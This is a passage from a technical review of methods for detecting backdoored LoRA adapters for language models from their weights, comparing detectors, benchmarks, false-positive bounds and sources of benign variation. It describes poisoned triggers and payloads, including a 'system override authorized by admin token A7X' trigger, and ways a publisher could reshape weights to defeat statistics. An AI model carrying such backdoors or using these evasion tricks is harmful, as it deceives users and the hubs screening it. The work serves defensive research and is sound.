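Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues chose the layer and rank by combining four measures of how well benign and poisoned adapters separate. They rescaled each measure so that the worst setting tested scored 0 and the best scored 1, then averaged the four. At rank 16 this average was 0.27 in layer 3, 0.07 in layer 9, 0.79 in layer 21 and 0.74 in layer 27. Rank mattered less. In layer 21 the average was 0.61 at rank 8 and 0.75 at rank 32. The detector uses layer 21 and rank 16. Some of the measures came from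 the model's internal activations, so choosing these settings required running models, although the finished detector does not.

According to the first version, all the benchmark's adapters targeted layer 21, and the later comparison of layers also refers to a single fine-tuned layer. If the adapters changed only that layer, the whole backdoor had to be in the layer the detector examines. An attacker has no reason to limit the changes in that way. The twenty features also cover only attention. Lelle adapted both the attention projections and the MLP blocks, the other main part of each layer, and traced the backdoor mostly to MLP blocks in the middle and late layers. Interfering with one MLP matrix there cut the response to the trigger from 73% to 3%, while interfering with the value projections made no meaningful difference.

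The weights sometimes also show what the backdoor makes the model output. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues took the main direction in which the output projection's update changes the model's internal state and listed the twenty tokens that this direction promotes most. They then recorded the rank of the first token related to "HACKED", or 21 if there was none. The average rank was 21.0 for benign adapters, 20.35 for those trained with 1% poisoned examples, 9.59 with 3% and 4.75 with 5%. An analyst could therefore often identify the payload from a heavily poisoned adapter but almost never from a lightly poisoned one, although the detector flagged those too.

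The base model affected the statistics more than poisoning did. In a separate analysis of 2,104 adapters, the researchers averaged each statistic over all of an adapter's matrices and compared the resulting vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity averaged 0.322 for pairs from the same model family and −0.154 for pairs from different families. Within each family, poisoning moved the average in a reproducible direction. But the poisoned adapters of the three families did not cluster in a single region of the feature space, so a defender has to recalibrate the detector for every new family.

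### A classifier over whole weight matrices

*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024; published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025) feeds an adapter's weights directly to a neural network instead of computing summary statistics. For each layer, it multiplies out the low-rank updates to the query and value projections, so that adapters of different ranks have the same shape, and stacks the resulting matrices. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, so each adapter becomes 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or about 1.07 billion numbers. A convolutional layer compresses this input, and a few more layers classify the adapter as benign or backdoored.

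Sun and colleagues also built a benchmark, PADBench, of 13,300 adapters. The tasks include classifying film reviews and news items, answering questions and following instructions. For the two classification tasks they used four triggers: a rare word such as "cf", a fixed sentence about watching a 3D film, a particular sentence structure, and a biblical style of writing. They poisoned 5% of the training examples. They drew the training data for benign and backdoored adapters at random from the same data sets.

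On Llama-2-7B, average accuracy was at least 98.3% for all eleven combinations of data set and attack. One collection covered seven base models, from the small RoBERTa-base to Llama-2-13B, and accuracy on it ranged from 98.3% to 100%. Some of the backdoors in that collection rarely worked, but the classifier still recognised them. It may be detecting training on poisoned data, whether or not the attack succeeded, which would still be useful for screening.

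An older detector, which runs the suspect model on learned queries, was 88% accurate on a sentiment task and 51% accurate on instruction-following. PEFTGuard was 99% and 100% accurate on the same tasks.

The classifier needed few training examples for such a large input. With 100 adapters it was 97% accurate on one collection, and with 200 it made no errors. Its accuracy depended heavily on the convolutional layer. When Sun and colleagues replaced that layer with one that averages blocks of weights, accuracy on a news-classification attack fell from 98% to 50%. A layer that keeps only the largest value in each block gave 89%. This suggests that much of the evidence is in extreme values, which averaging dilutes. The large weight on kurtosis in the first version of the twenty-feature detector is consistent with this.

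A classifier trained on one base model's adapters can't be used on adapters for another base model whose matrices have a different shape. A hub would have to train a separate classifier for each such model, using a hundred or more adapters that it made itself, about half of them poisoned.

### Unfamiliar attacks and training methods

Both detectors can be used without knowing the trigger, but they are not blind in the steganalyst's sense because they were trained on labelled poisoned adapters. Sun and colleagues tested how well the detectors do against an attack their designers never ran.

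They trained a classifier on adapters with one kind of trigger and tested it on adapters with the others. The table gives accuracy, with the AUC in brackets. For the last column, they trained the classifier on adapters with the three kinds of trigger that were not in the test.

| Tested on | Trained on fixed sentence | Trained on rare word | Trained on sentence structure | Trained on biblical style | Trained on the other three |
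|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 98% (1.00) | 50% (0.67) | 61% (0.85) | 50% (0.72) | 93% (0.92) |
| Rare word | 54% (0.85) | 100% (1.00) | 57% (0.83) | 50% (0.80) | 90% (0.95) |
| Sentence structure | 54% (0.89) | 50% (0.72) | 99% (1.00) | 50% (0.85) | 91% (0.99) |
| Biblical style | 64% (0.97) | 50% (0.66) | 95% (0.99) | 100% (1.00) | 95% (0.99) |

Most of the classifiers trained on one attack did little better than chance on another. The AUCs are higher than the accuracies because the classifiers often still ranked backdoored adapters above benign ones, but put nearly all adapters, backdoored and benign alike, on the same side of the threshold. A better threshold would have raised the accuracy in some cases, but finding it requires labelled examples of the new attack, which a defender doesn't have when the attack is unknown.

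Training on three attacks raised accuracy on the fourth to between 90% and 95%. Lyu and Farid's image detector similarly did better against unfamiliar programs after training on two known ones. But Sun and colleagues also changed the training procedure, using a loss that pulls adapters of the same class together and averaging the weights of three classifiers, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the extra attacks. All four attacks shared a task, a base model and a poisoning rate.

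Changes in rank had little effect on accuracy: a classifier trained on adapters of rank 256 was at least 96% accurate at ranks from 8 to 2,048. A classifier trained on ordinary LoRA adapters was also at least 99% accurate on three close variants of LoRA. On a fourth variant, AdaLoRA, which adjusts the rank during training, its accuracy was 50% and its AUC was 0.000.

An AUC of zero means that every backdoored AdaLoRA adapter scored below every benign one. The ordinary LoRA classifier therefore separated the two groups perfectly but ranked them in reverse, whereas an AUC of 0.5 would have meant that it ranked them no better than chance. A classifier trained on AdaLoRA adapters separated them correctly.

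*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) reports the same result with a different detector and a different kind of harm. Paul made 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B and computed statistics much like those of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, plus the directions of the main singular vectors. Some adapters came from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two answers, with the preferences reversed so that the model learned to prefer the worse one. A classifier separated these adapters from healthy ones with an AUC of 1.00. Its AUC was 0.00 on other harmful adapters, which Paul built without any training by calculating a direction in the model's activations and writing it into the matrices.

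The second group is not a realistic threat, because its adapters could no longer produce coherent text. But the reversal shows that both classifiers had learned a boundary that worked for one way of making adapters and put harmful adapters made a different way on the benign side. A very low score from such a detector is reassuring only if the adapter was made in a way similar to those the detector was trained on.

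### Earlier contests and detectors without poisoned examples

Weight-only detection was used on other models before it was applied to adapters. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran TrojAI, a programme in which teams competed to find backdoors in many kinds of model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that computes means, norms, singular values and similar statistics from a model's weights and passes them to a standard classifier. Its AUC was at least 0.95 in five of seven rounds, including one on language tasks. It was 0.75 in a round on object detection and 0.72 in the last of three rounds on malware classifiers.

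With the data set and trigger fixed, detection became less accurate as models grew. Reese and colleagues' explanation is that a large model can spread a backdoor over many small changes, while a small one needs fewer, larger ones. This fits the square root law's prediction, but they warn that other factors also changed with size. Larger models yield more features, so the classifier needs more training examples, and the architectures were not strictly comparable. They conclude that weight analysis works best on small models when reference models are available. Searching for the trigger by running the model was arguably more successful overall, especially on larger models.

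*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes an even simpler method, a linear classifier applied to selected weights. In TrojAI's question-answering round, subtracting a reference model's weights before classification raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.97, which supports examining updates instead of whole models. On object detection, the method's AUC was 0.96 in one round but only 0.52 in a later one.

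Networks trained from random starting weights are also hard to classify because corresponding neurons can end up in different positions. Sorting the weights by size before classifying them raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on one set of small image classifiers. Sorting hurt detection on models that shared a pretrained starting point, lowering the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80 for one architecture. Adapters for the same base model are easier to classify because the frozen base keeps corresponding neurons in the same positions.

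The detectors above all learned from poisoned models. Two recent detectors did not, although neither has worked on adapters so far. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the token to which an update has made the model's early layers unusually sensitive. The method scores every token in the vocabulary and compares each score with that token's scores in a few clean fine-tuned models. This comparison is essential because the raw scores mostly reflect the base model, as shown by a correlation of 0.78 between the full token rankings of two unrelated clean models. For a backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the highest-ranked token was "ledger". The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models.

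This method is close to detection from covers alone, and it exploits the fact that a backdoored model must detect its trigger. But Khilar tested it only on models whose ordinary weights had been fine-tuned, with at most half a billion parameters. An attacker who knows the method can also defeat it.

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tested a detection method on adapters. A script compares the fine-tuned weights with the base model and makes a one-page list of the tokens that the change affects most. A large language model reads the list together with a short description of what the fine-tuning was meant to do. The backdoor made a 270-million-parameter model write code that sent web requests to the wrong host. The method flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models when all the transformer-layer weights had been trained, and correctly described the change each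 time, but it flagged none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters.

The adapters contained working backdoors. When the same language model read a comparison of the base model's and the adapted model's outputs on six ordinary tasks, it flagged 41 of the 48. The page of weights was poorly suited to these adapters because half of it covers the last MLP block, and the adapters changed only attention. Bulut's result therefore doesn't rule out reading adapters this way. Still, the methods that have worked well on adapters were developed using examples of poisoned ones. Lelle's method needs only a threshold on a single norm statistic, but Lelle identified that statistic by comparing clean adapters with poisoned ones.

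### What separates the two groups

A detector's perfect score on a benchmark shows that the benign and poisoned adapters differ, but the backdoor may not be the cause. If researchers trained the benign adapters on mathematics problems and the poisoned ones on film reviews, a detector could score 100% by recognising the effects of training on film reviews.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues name the eight data sets behind their benign adapters but not the data behind the poisoned ones. If the poisoned adapters came from one data set, or from a separate batch of runs with slightly different settings, those differences could account for some of the separation between the two groups. Training both groups on the same mix for the same number of steps would rule this out. The payload becomes easier to read as the poisoning rate rises, which shows that poisoning does change the weights in the expected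 way. At 1% poisoning, however, that trace almost disappears while detection stays perfect, so knowing the training data would help most there.

In the first test in Paul's study, the harmful adapters came from DPO and the healthy ones from ordinary supervised training on good answers, so the AUC of 1.00 could reflect the training method instead of the harm. A cleaner comparison used two sets of DPO adapters trained with identical settings. They differed only in whether Paul had reversed preferences about harmlessness or about helpfulness. This comparison also gave an AUC of 1.00, but the test included five adapters and all the training runs used the same random seed.

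PEFTGuard provides stronger evidence that poisoning leaves a trace in an adapter's weights. Its benign and backdoored adapters share data sets, so its classifier's accuracy is hard to explain without such a trace. But this doesn't establish how the classifier would treat a benign adapter for a task that wasn't in the classifier's training data.

The twenty-feature detector has not been tested on benign adapters from unseen tasks either. The first version lists the benign test adapters' tasks as Alpaca, Dolly, GSM8K and SQuADv2, all of which are also in the calibration set. The later version's test tasks are in its calibration set too. This is like testing a steganalysis detector on new photographs from the same cameras used to train it. A harder test would leave one task, say programming, out of calibration and count how many benign programming adapters the detector flags. This would only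 require splitting the existing adapters differently.

Benign adapters with a narrow purpose might be especially hard to distinguish from backdoored ones. Bulut points out that a small, targeted change can be legitimate, as when a company asks a supplier to make its model use a new internal web address. Such an adapter has learned one simple rule, which is what high concentration and low entropy are supposed to reveal. Benign adapters trained on broad collections of instructions and questions do little to help a classifier make this distinction. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that a check for concentrated weight differences also found anomalies in a harmless adaptation used as a control. Bulut included 16 models with harmless hidden rules, and the language model flagged none of them. However, it could compare the weights with a description of the intended change,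 and a detector given only twenty statistics has no such description.

### How many flagged adapters would be poisoned

The tests were also small. If a detector's true false positive rate is p, the probability that it flags none of 50 benign adapters is (1 − p)⁵⁰, which falls to 5% at p = 0.058. Flagging none of 50 is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a false positive rate of up to 5.8%. For the first version, which flagged one of 50, the same bound is about 9%, although the abstract gives the rate as less than 2%.

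Pooling the three base models gives no false alarms in 150 and lowers the bound to 2.0%, assuming the three separately calibrated detectors have the same error rate. PEFTGuard's test sets were of similar size. The collection with the most detailed figures had 400 adapters for training and validation and about 100 for testing, presumably half of them benign. Khilar's method flagged none of six clean models, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 39%. Bulut used 320 clean models, each with its own seed and data, and flagged seven. That is a rate of 2.2% with an upper bound of 4.07%, which is lower than Khilar's bound despite the false alarms because the sample was larger.

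Suppose one adapter in 1,000 is poisoned and the detector catches every one. The table shows what happens among 1,000 adapters:

| False positive rate | Benign adapters flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 50% |
| 1% | 10 | 9% |
| 2% | 20 | 5% |
| 5.8% | 58 | 2% |

All four rates are compatible with the perfect scores on 50 benign adapters. At 1%, a hub that deleted every adapter the detector flagged would remove ten benign adapters for each poisoned one. The hub could still use the detector to choose which adapters to review, because reviewers would examine only 11 adapters instead of 1,000. At 5.8%, they would examine 59.

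The fallback rule for the threshold suits a hub badly because it gives equal weight to a one-percentage-point rise in the detection rate and in the false alarm rate. If 100 of a hub's 100,000 adapters are poisoned, catching one more poisoned adapter makes up for flagging 999 more benign ones under this rule.

A detector would have to scan about 3,000 benign adapters without a false alarm to establish with 95% confidence that its false positive rate is below 0.1%. Making that many is feasible, since PADBench alone has 13,300 adapters. But the calculation assumes that the benign test adapters are a random sample of those the detector will scan in use. Testing it on 3,000 more adapters trained on Alpaca and GSM8K with the same settings would lower the bound only for adapters of that kind, whereas people who upload adapters to a hub choose their own tasks, ranks, layers and learning rates.

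## Whether benign adapters have a stable distribution

A weight statistic is useful only if poisoning shifts it by more than it varies among benign adapters, including adapters from publishers the defender has not seen. Lelle's study is the most direct test of this so far, and its results differ by base model.

### How much variation a detector can tolerate

Let Δ be the average shift that poisoning causes in a weight statistic, and s the standard deviation of that statistic among benign adapters. The ratio d = Δ/s determines how well the statistic can separate the two groups. If both groups follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, the difference between a random poisoned adapter and a random benign one has mean Δ and standard deviation √2 · s. The poisoned adapter therefore scores higher with probability

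AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

| d | AUC | Poisoned adapters caught at 1% false positives | At 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 0.57 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 9% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 37% | 14% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 75% | 46% |
| 4.2 | 0.999 | 97% | 87% |

A detector with an AUC of 0.92 still misses six in seven poisoned adapters at the false positive rate a hub needs. A hub would want a d of about 4.

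The value of s has to cover every way in which benign adapters on the hub differ. For independent sources of variation, the variances add up:

s² = s²(seed) + s²(task) + s²(training settings) + …

An experiment that varies only the random seed measures only the first of these terms, so its d is likely to be higher than the one a hub would get.

### One statistic, two sizes of model

Lelle started with Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, and adapted seven matrices in each layer: the four attention projections and the MLP block's gate, up and down matrices. That makes 196 updates per adapter. Lelle divided the Frobenius norm of each update by the square root of its number of entries, which gives the typical size of an entry and makes large and small matrices comparable. The detector's statistic is the standard deviation of these 196 sizes, which measures how unevenly an adapter spreads its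 changes over the model.

In benign adapters, the updates to the gate and up matrices were larger than the rest. Poisoning increased this unevenness by raising their average size by 2.9% and 2.6%, while attention updates grew by only 0.4% to 1.4%.

Lelle compared four benign adapters with thirty poisoned ones, each trained on 15 to 24 poisoned examples. All the adapters were trained for 200 steps on the same task and clean data, with the same rank and learning rate. The lowest poisoned value was above the highest benign one, for an AUC of 1.000. Based on the published ranges, the gap between those two values is only about a third of the spread of the benign group, although Lelle describes it as large compared with that spread.

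Lelle then repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 7B, with four benign adapters and nineteen poisoned ones, and the groups overlapped almost completely. In units of 10⁻⁶, the results were:

| | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Benign range | 102.4 to 105.2 | 57.8 to 63.2 |
| Poisoned range | 106.2 to 111.9 | 57.3 to 64.2 |
| Average shift from poisoning | 4.6 | 0.53 |
| Standard deviation of benign adapters | 1.1 | 2.1 |
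| Shift divided by standard deviation (d) | about 4.2 | about 0.26 |
| AUC predicted by Φ(d/√2) | 0.999 | 0.573 |
| AUC measured | 1.000 | 0.645 |

The shift became about nine times smaller and the benign variation about twice as large. None of the 19 statistics Lelle tried had an AUC above 0.70 on the larger model. The best one, the average size of the MLP updates, flagged nine of the nineteen poisoned adapters and none of the benign ones.

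The backdoors were more effective on the larger model. With five poisoned examples, attack success averaged 26% on the larger model and was zero on the smaller one. With fifteen, it averaged 96% and 31%, respectively. A more effective backdoor can therefore leave a fainter trace in these statistics. Lelle suggests that the larger model was already closer to being able to do the task, so training had to change its weights less.

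The random seed explains most of the variation on the larger model. Across all poison counts, including zero, adapters trained with seed 1 had values between 57.3 and 60.0, those with seed 2 between 61.4 and 63.8, and those with seed 42 between 62.3 and 64.2. A benign adapter with seed 42 had a higher value than any poisoned adapter with seed 1. Lelle attributes the differences between seeds to the random initial values of A, but the seed also set the order of the training examples, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

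Even the small shift of 0.53 may come mostly from the seed. Fifteen of the poisoned adapters, five from each of the three seeds, averaged about 61.4, compared with 61.3 for the benign ones. The other four, trained with 20 to 50 poisoned examples, averaged 63.6, but all four used seed 42, which gave high values even without poison.

### What the statistic responds to

On the 1.5B model, Lelle also trained one adapter with three poisoned examples and one with five. The trigger never succeeded on either adapter, but their values were 106.0 and 110.1, both above the benign maximum of 105.2. The statistic was therefore responding to something about training on poisoned data, even without a working backdoor.

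This would be useful in a screening tool, since a hub would want to know about failed attacks too. But the statistic may rise for reasons unrelated to the trigger. Every poisoned example was an injection with the wrong label, and an adapter may need larger weights to fit a few examples that contradict the rest. Benign data sets contain labelling mistakes too. The obvious control would be to add 25 mislabelled examples without a trigger and see whether the statistic rises as much. If it did, the detector would flag careless publishers as well as malicious ones.

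### A different statistic on a third model

Lelle's third base model was Llama 3.2 1B, with three benign adapters and three poisoned ones. The statistic that had separated the groups perfectly on the smaller Qwen model was close to guessing, while several others separated them perfectly. The table gives AUCs:

| Statistic | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of update sizes | 1.000 | 0.645 | 0.556 |
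| Average update size | 0.983 | 0.684 | 1.000 |
| Average size, MLP only | 0.992 | 0.697 | 1.000 |
| Average size, attention only | 0.900 | 0.605 | 1.000 |
| Size of B relative to A | 0.867 | 0.658 | 1.000 |
| Spectral entropy, MLP only | 0.917 | 0.658 | 0.778 |

The two models also learned different triggers from the same poisoned examples. The Qwen model reacted to "RFC", while the Llama model reacted to "per", the first word of the trigger phrase. In the two adapters where the attack worked well, prefixes beginning with a lowercase "per", including the meaningless "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", triggered the backdoor about 90% of the time. Lelle suggests that a narrow trigger concentrates the change in a few matrices, while a broad one raises all of them a little. That would explain the switch from unevenness to average size, but two base models are not enough to establish it.

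Six adapters are also too few to show that the new statistics work. If poisoning had no effect, a given statistic would still rank all three poisoned adapters on top one time in twenty, and would separate the groups in either direction one time in ten. With 19 statistics to choose from, some perfect separations could easily be luck. The result on Qwen 1.5B, where four benign adapters all ranked below thirty others, is much harder to attribute to luck. If all 34 adapters were interchangeable, this would happen only about once in 46,000 tries.

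### What four benign adapters can establish

Lelle gives strong evidence that poisoning changed the weights of the 1.5B model, but weak evidence about the false positive rate. Lelle set the threshold at the highest of the four benign values. A fifth benign adapter from the same distribution is equally likely to have any rank among the five, so it has a 20% chance of exceeding the threshold. This is the expected false positive rate even for adapters trained on the same data with the same settings. With n benign adapters in the reference set, the expected rate is 1/(n + 1), so reducing it to 0.1% requires 999 of them.

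The ratio of 4.2 is also uncertain because four values give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. For a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could be from 0.57 to 3.7 times the estimate, at 95% confidence. This puts the ratio, d, between about 1.1 and 7.4, and the AUC between 0.79 and nearly 1. The perfect separation of the 34 adapters makes the low end unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a d of 2 or 3, at which a hub would miss more than half of the poisoned adapters.

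On the 7B model, the average of the four benign adapters has a standard error of about 1.05, twice the shift Lelle measured, so the data do not show whether poisoning raised the statistic. The gap between the predicted AUC of 0.573 and the measured 0.645 is not evidence against the formula either, because with four benign adapters and nineteen poisoned ones, random guessing would produce AUCs with a standard deviation of about 0.16.

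Lelle argues that a larger benign group could not make the statistic work on the 7B model, because more benign adapters can raise the highest benign value but not lower it. This is correct for the threshold. More adapters would improve the estimate of d, but they would not reduce the effect of the seed.

### Rank can be corrected for, the seed cannot

Lelle also trained twelve adapters for Qwen 1.5B at ranks 8 and 32, half of them with 25 poisoned examples. The unevenness statistic separated the groups at each rank, but at very different levels:

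| Rank | Benign range (10⁻⁶) | Poisoned range (10⁻⁶) | Flagged with the rank-16 threshold of 105.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 77.5 to 81.3 | 82.9 to 85.5 | no adapters |
| 16 | 102.4 to 105.2 | 106.2 to 111.9 | all 30 poisoned, no benign |
| 32 | 125.5 to 128.1 | 130.4 to 134.3 | all 3 poisoned, all 3 benign |

Doubling the rank moved the statistic about five times as far as poisoning did. A detector that ignored rank would be useless on a hub where publishers choose the rank themselves. But the defender can read the rank from the adapter's configuration file, or count the columns of B, and compare the suspect adapter only with benign ones of the same rank.

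Total variance is the variance between ranks plus the average variance within a rank. Knowing the rank removes the first part. The same is true of anything else the defender can read from the file, such as which matrices the publisher adapted and, usually, the name of the base model. Even a large effect doesn't hinder detection if the defender knows its cause, much as a steganalyst who knows which camera took a photograph can train on images from that camera.

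Lelle's statistic omits α, another number in the configuration file, although the model multiplies BA by α/r before adding it to the base weights. If α was 16 at all three ranks, as Lelle's description implies, this factor was 2 at rank 8, 1 at rank 16 and 0.5 at rank 32. Including it would change the benign ranges to roughly 155–163, 102–105 and 63–64, so the statistic would fall with rank instead of rising. A detector needs a threshold for each rank either way, but it should probably also include α, because a publisher could double α and halve B without changing the model's behaviour.

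The seed is different because the configuration file doesn't record it. Even a defender who guessed that it was 42 would need the publisher's data and training code to work out its effect. This effect therefore stays in s however carefully the defender chooses the reference set. It was small enough to tolerate on the 1.5B model, but four times the shift from poisoning on the 7B model.

By contrast, a test that runs the adapter could keep the same threshold on all three base models. Lelle put each of 20 prefixes in front of injections, measured how often the adapter called them benign with each prefix, and subtracted the average rate from the highest. On the 1.5B model, a threshold of 0.025 separated the benign adapters from the poisoned ones. It also classified every adapter correctly in a small test on the 7B model, where the benign adapter scored 0.016 and the poisoned ones at least 0.38.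 The threshold worked on Llama too, where the benign adapter scored 0.012 and the poisoned ones at least 0.168.

This threshold probably applies across base models, ranks and seeds, because an adapter without a backdoor should rarely react to an odd prefix and so should score near zero. Update size has no such baseline, since even a benign adapter has to change the weights.

The behavioural test has weaknesses too. Each of the two new models had only one benign adapter, and a later benign adapter for the 1.5B model scored 0.031, above the threshold, with a longer list of prefixes. The test also depends on having a prefix close to the trigger. Lelle trained another backdoor on the phrase "system override authorized by admin token A7X" and removed everything similar from the list. The poisoned adapters then scored 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, and a benign one scored 0.029.

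### Two conflicting fingerprints

The two most detailed studies disagree about how backdoors change weights, so a defender may need more than a rough idea of what benign adapters look like. Lelle found that poisoned adapters had larger updates, and that measures of how far one singular value dominates performed close to chance at detecting them. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, whose detector uses twenty statistics from attention updates, found that size was the weakest indicator and that concentration, entropy and kurtosis were all better.

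| | Lelle, Qwen 1.5B | Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, three base models |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of update size | 0.98 | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| AUC of concentration | 0.52 to 0.64 | 0.75 to 0.83 |
| AUC of spectral entropy | 0.81 to 0.92 | 0.75 to 0.82 |
| AUC of kurtosis | not reported | 0.79 to 0.98 |
| Layers adapted | all 28 | layer 21 |
| Matrices adapted | attention and MLP | attention |
| Tasks of the benign adapters | one | eight |
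| Benign adapters | 4 | 400 |
| Effect of the backdoor | changes a label | prints "HACKED" |
| Share of poisoned examples | 2.7% to 4.2% | 1%, 3% or 5% |

The conflict is smaller than it first appears. Lelle considers the data decisive evidence that a backdoor does not appear as a dominant singular direction. But Lelle's poisoned adapters did have lower spectral entropy, with an AUC of 0.92 in the MLP updates, so their singular values must have become somewhat less even without the largest one standing out.

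Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues scored each statistic separately for each attention projection, counting either higher or lower values as the sign of poisoning, whichever worked better, and then averaged the scores. A statistic that was higher in poisoned adapters for one projection and lower for another could therefore still score well. A high score shows that the statistic helped distinguish poisoned adapters from benign ones, but not that poisoned adapters were always more concentrated.

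The variety of benign tasks probably explains much of the disagreement about size. All of Lelle's adapters learned the same task from the same clean examples, so even a 3% increase was visible. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used eight tasks, which probably need updates of different sizes. If those sizes had a standard deviation of 10%, a 3% increase would give a d of 0.3 and an AUC of 0.58, which is about what they found. Concentration and entropy don't depend on an update's overall size, so this variation would affect them less.

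Different payloads may explain the disagreement about concentration. Lelle's backdoor makes the adapter answer "BENIGN", which the legitimate task has already taught it to do, so it only has to connect the trigger to an existing output. An adapter that prints "HACKED" has to learn to produce a word that its task never used, which is more likely to add a strong, separate direction to the update. This would explain why the payload was often readable in heavily poisoned updates, but not why detection was still perfect at 1% poisoning.

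The choice of layers could also matter. A backdoor confined to one layer's attention matrices has few directions available, while one spread over 196 updates may need only a small change in each. Lelle averaged each statistic over many matrices, which would hide a strong concentration in a few of them.

Theory doesn't settle the question. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expect a backdoor to dominate an update, and they cite Luong and Chen's *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) in support. That paper studies the opposite situation, in which the base model already has a backdoor and the user trains a LoRA adapter on clean data to remove it. Luong and Chen found that this usually fails because the adapter's singular values are far smaller than those of the original weights and its directions match the clean task poorly. Their result concerns how strong an adapter must be to suppress a backdoor,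 and doesn't imply that an adapter which installs one has a dominant singular value.

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by training both payloads on the same task, once in a single layer and once in all layers, and computing both sets of statistics. Until someone does this, a defender can't say in advance which statistics an unknown backdoor will change.

### Different files with the same update

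Some weight statistics also vary for a reason unrelated to what the adapter learned. Doubling B and halving A, which leaves BA unchanged, is the simplest case of a much larger freedom. For any invertible matrix G with r rows and r columns,

(BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA

so a publisher can replace B with BG and A with G⁻¹A without changing any output. At rank 16, G has 256 entries that the publisher can choose almost freely for each adapted matrix. Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on LoRAs*, worked out what this freedom means for programs that take adapters as input.

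In the earlier example, B is the column (1, 0) and A is the row (3, 4), with norms 1 and 5. If G is the number 10, B becomes (10, 0) and A becomes (0.3, 0.4), with norms 10 and 0.5. The ratio of B's norm to A's rises from 0.2 to 20, while BA still has the rows (3, 4) and (0, 0).

The singular values, Frobenius norm, entropy and kurtosis of BA are unaffected. Any statistic computed from A or B separately can change, including the size of B relative to A, which was one of the statistics that perfectly separated Lelle's six Llama adapters. A publisher could set that statistic to almost any value with a few lines of code, and software that merges or compresses adapters may change it unintentionally.

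The freedom also hurts classifiers that learn from the raw numbers. In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) trained several networks to identify facial attributes in the training images of image-generation adapters from the adapters' weights. Three standard networks that read A and B directly had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.61. Their own method reached 0.90. It first computes the singular values and directions of BA, which are the same for every equivalent pair, apart from signs and ties.

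Using only the singular values also solves the problem, but it loses information. Putterman and colleagues point out that changing the sign of B reverses the update and can ruin the model, but leaves every singular value unchanged. Two adapters can therefore have the same norms, concentration and entropy but opposite effects.

### Evidence that adapters share structure

Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for regularity in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*. They analysed more than 1,200 neural networks, including 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B, each trained on a different language task. For each layer, they stacked the corresponding matrices from all the adapters, subtracted the average, and found that 16 or fewer directions, out of thousands, accounted for most of the remaining variation.

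Adapters rebuilt using only these shared directions still performed well, including on tasks not used to find the directions, while adapters rebuilt from the leftover directions did much worse. The pattern was similar for about 500 image classifiers downloaded from Hugging Face without selection. Five other classifiers, rebuilt from 16 shared directions, were 87.8% accurate on average, compared with 91.3% for the originals.

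This suggests that measuring only the part of an update outside the shared directions would detect backdoors better than measuring the whole update's norm. Suppose a backdoor adds a component perpendicular to the rest of the update and a quarter as large. The whole norm rises by only 3%, since √(1 + 0.25²) is about 1.03. But if the shared directions account for 95% of a benign update's squared norm, the part outside them has a norm of √0.05, or 22% of the total. If the backdoor lay entirely outside the shared directions, it would raise this to about 33%, an increase of half.

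It is unknown whether real backdoors lie outside the shared directions. Kaushik and colleagues tested how well these directions preserve a model's performance, not where backdoors lie. A backdoor that reuses an existing output, as Lelle's does, might lie largely within them. For detection to work, the part of an adapter outside the shared directions would also have to be about the same size in all benign adapters, but it could easily be larger in an adapter for an unusual task.

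Benign adapters could share the same 16 directions and still have a wide distribution. They could use those directions in any proportion and at any strength, so their norms and concentration could vary widely.

The 500 Mistral adapters also came from a single published collection, so they are better evidence of regularity across tasks than across publishers. If they all started from the same random A matrix, as they would with a fixed seed and rank, their trained A matrices would share directions for that reason alone. Kaushik and colleagues report the same kind of structure in networks trained from different starting points, which is evidence against a shared starting point as the general explanation. They offer their mathematical analysis as motivation, not as proof that the structure is universal.

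Their shared directions are specific to each architecture, which is consistent with Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' finding that adapters cluster by base model. Knowing the base model therefore removes a large source of variation, but adapters for the same base model still differed a good deal.

### Ordinary choices that change the weights

Much of the remaining variation comes from choices that every publisher makes, such as the size of the training set. In *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024) predicted this size from the weights. They fine-tuned more than 2,000 image-generation adapters and compared the singular values of each update with those of adapters whose training sets they knew. Choosing among six possible sizes from 1 to 50 images, they were correct 86% of the time, and 85% of the time when they used only the Frobenius norm.

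Smaller training sets produced larger updates, probably because the adapters overfitted. Poisoning also produced larger updates in Lelle's experiments. A detector based on update size could therefore flag a benign adapter trained on very little data and miss a poisoned one trained on a lot. These experiments used image models with tiny training sets, so the effect may be weaker in language models trained on thousands of examples.

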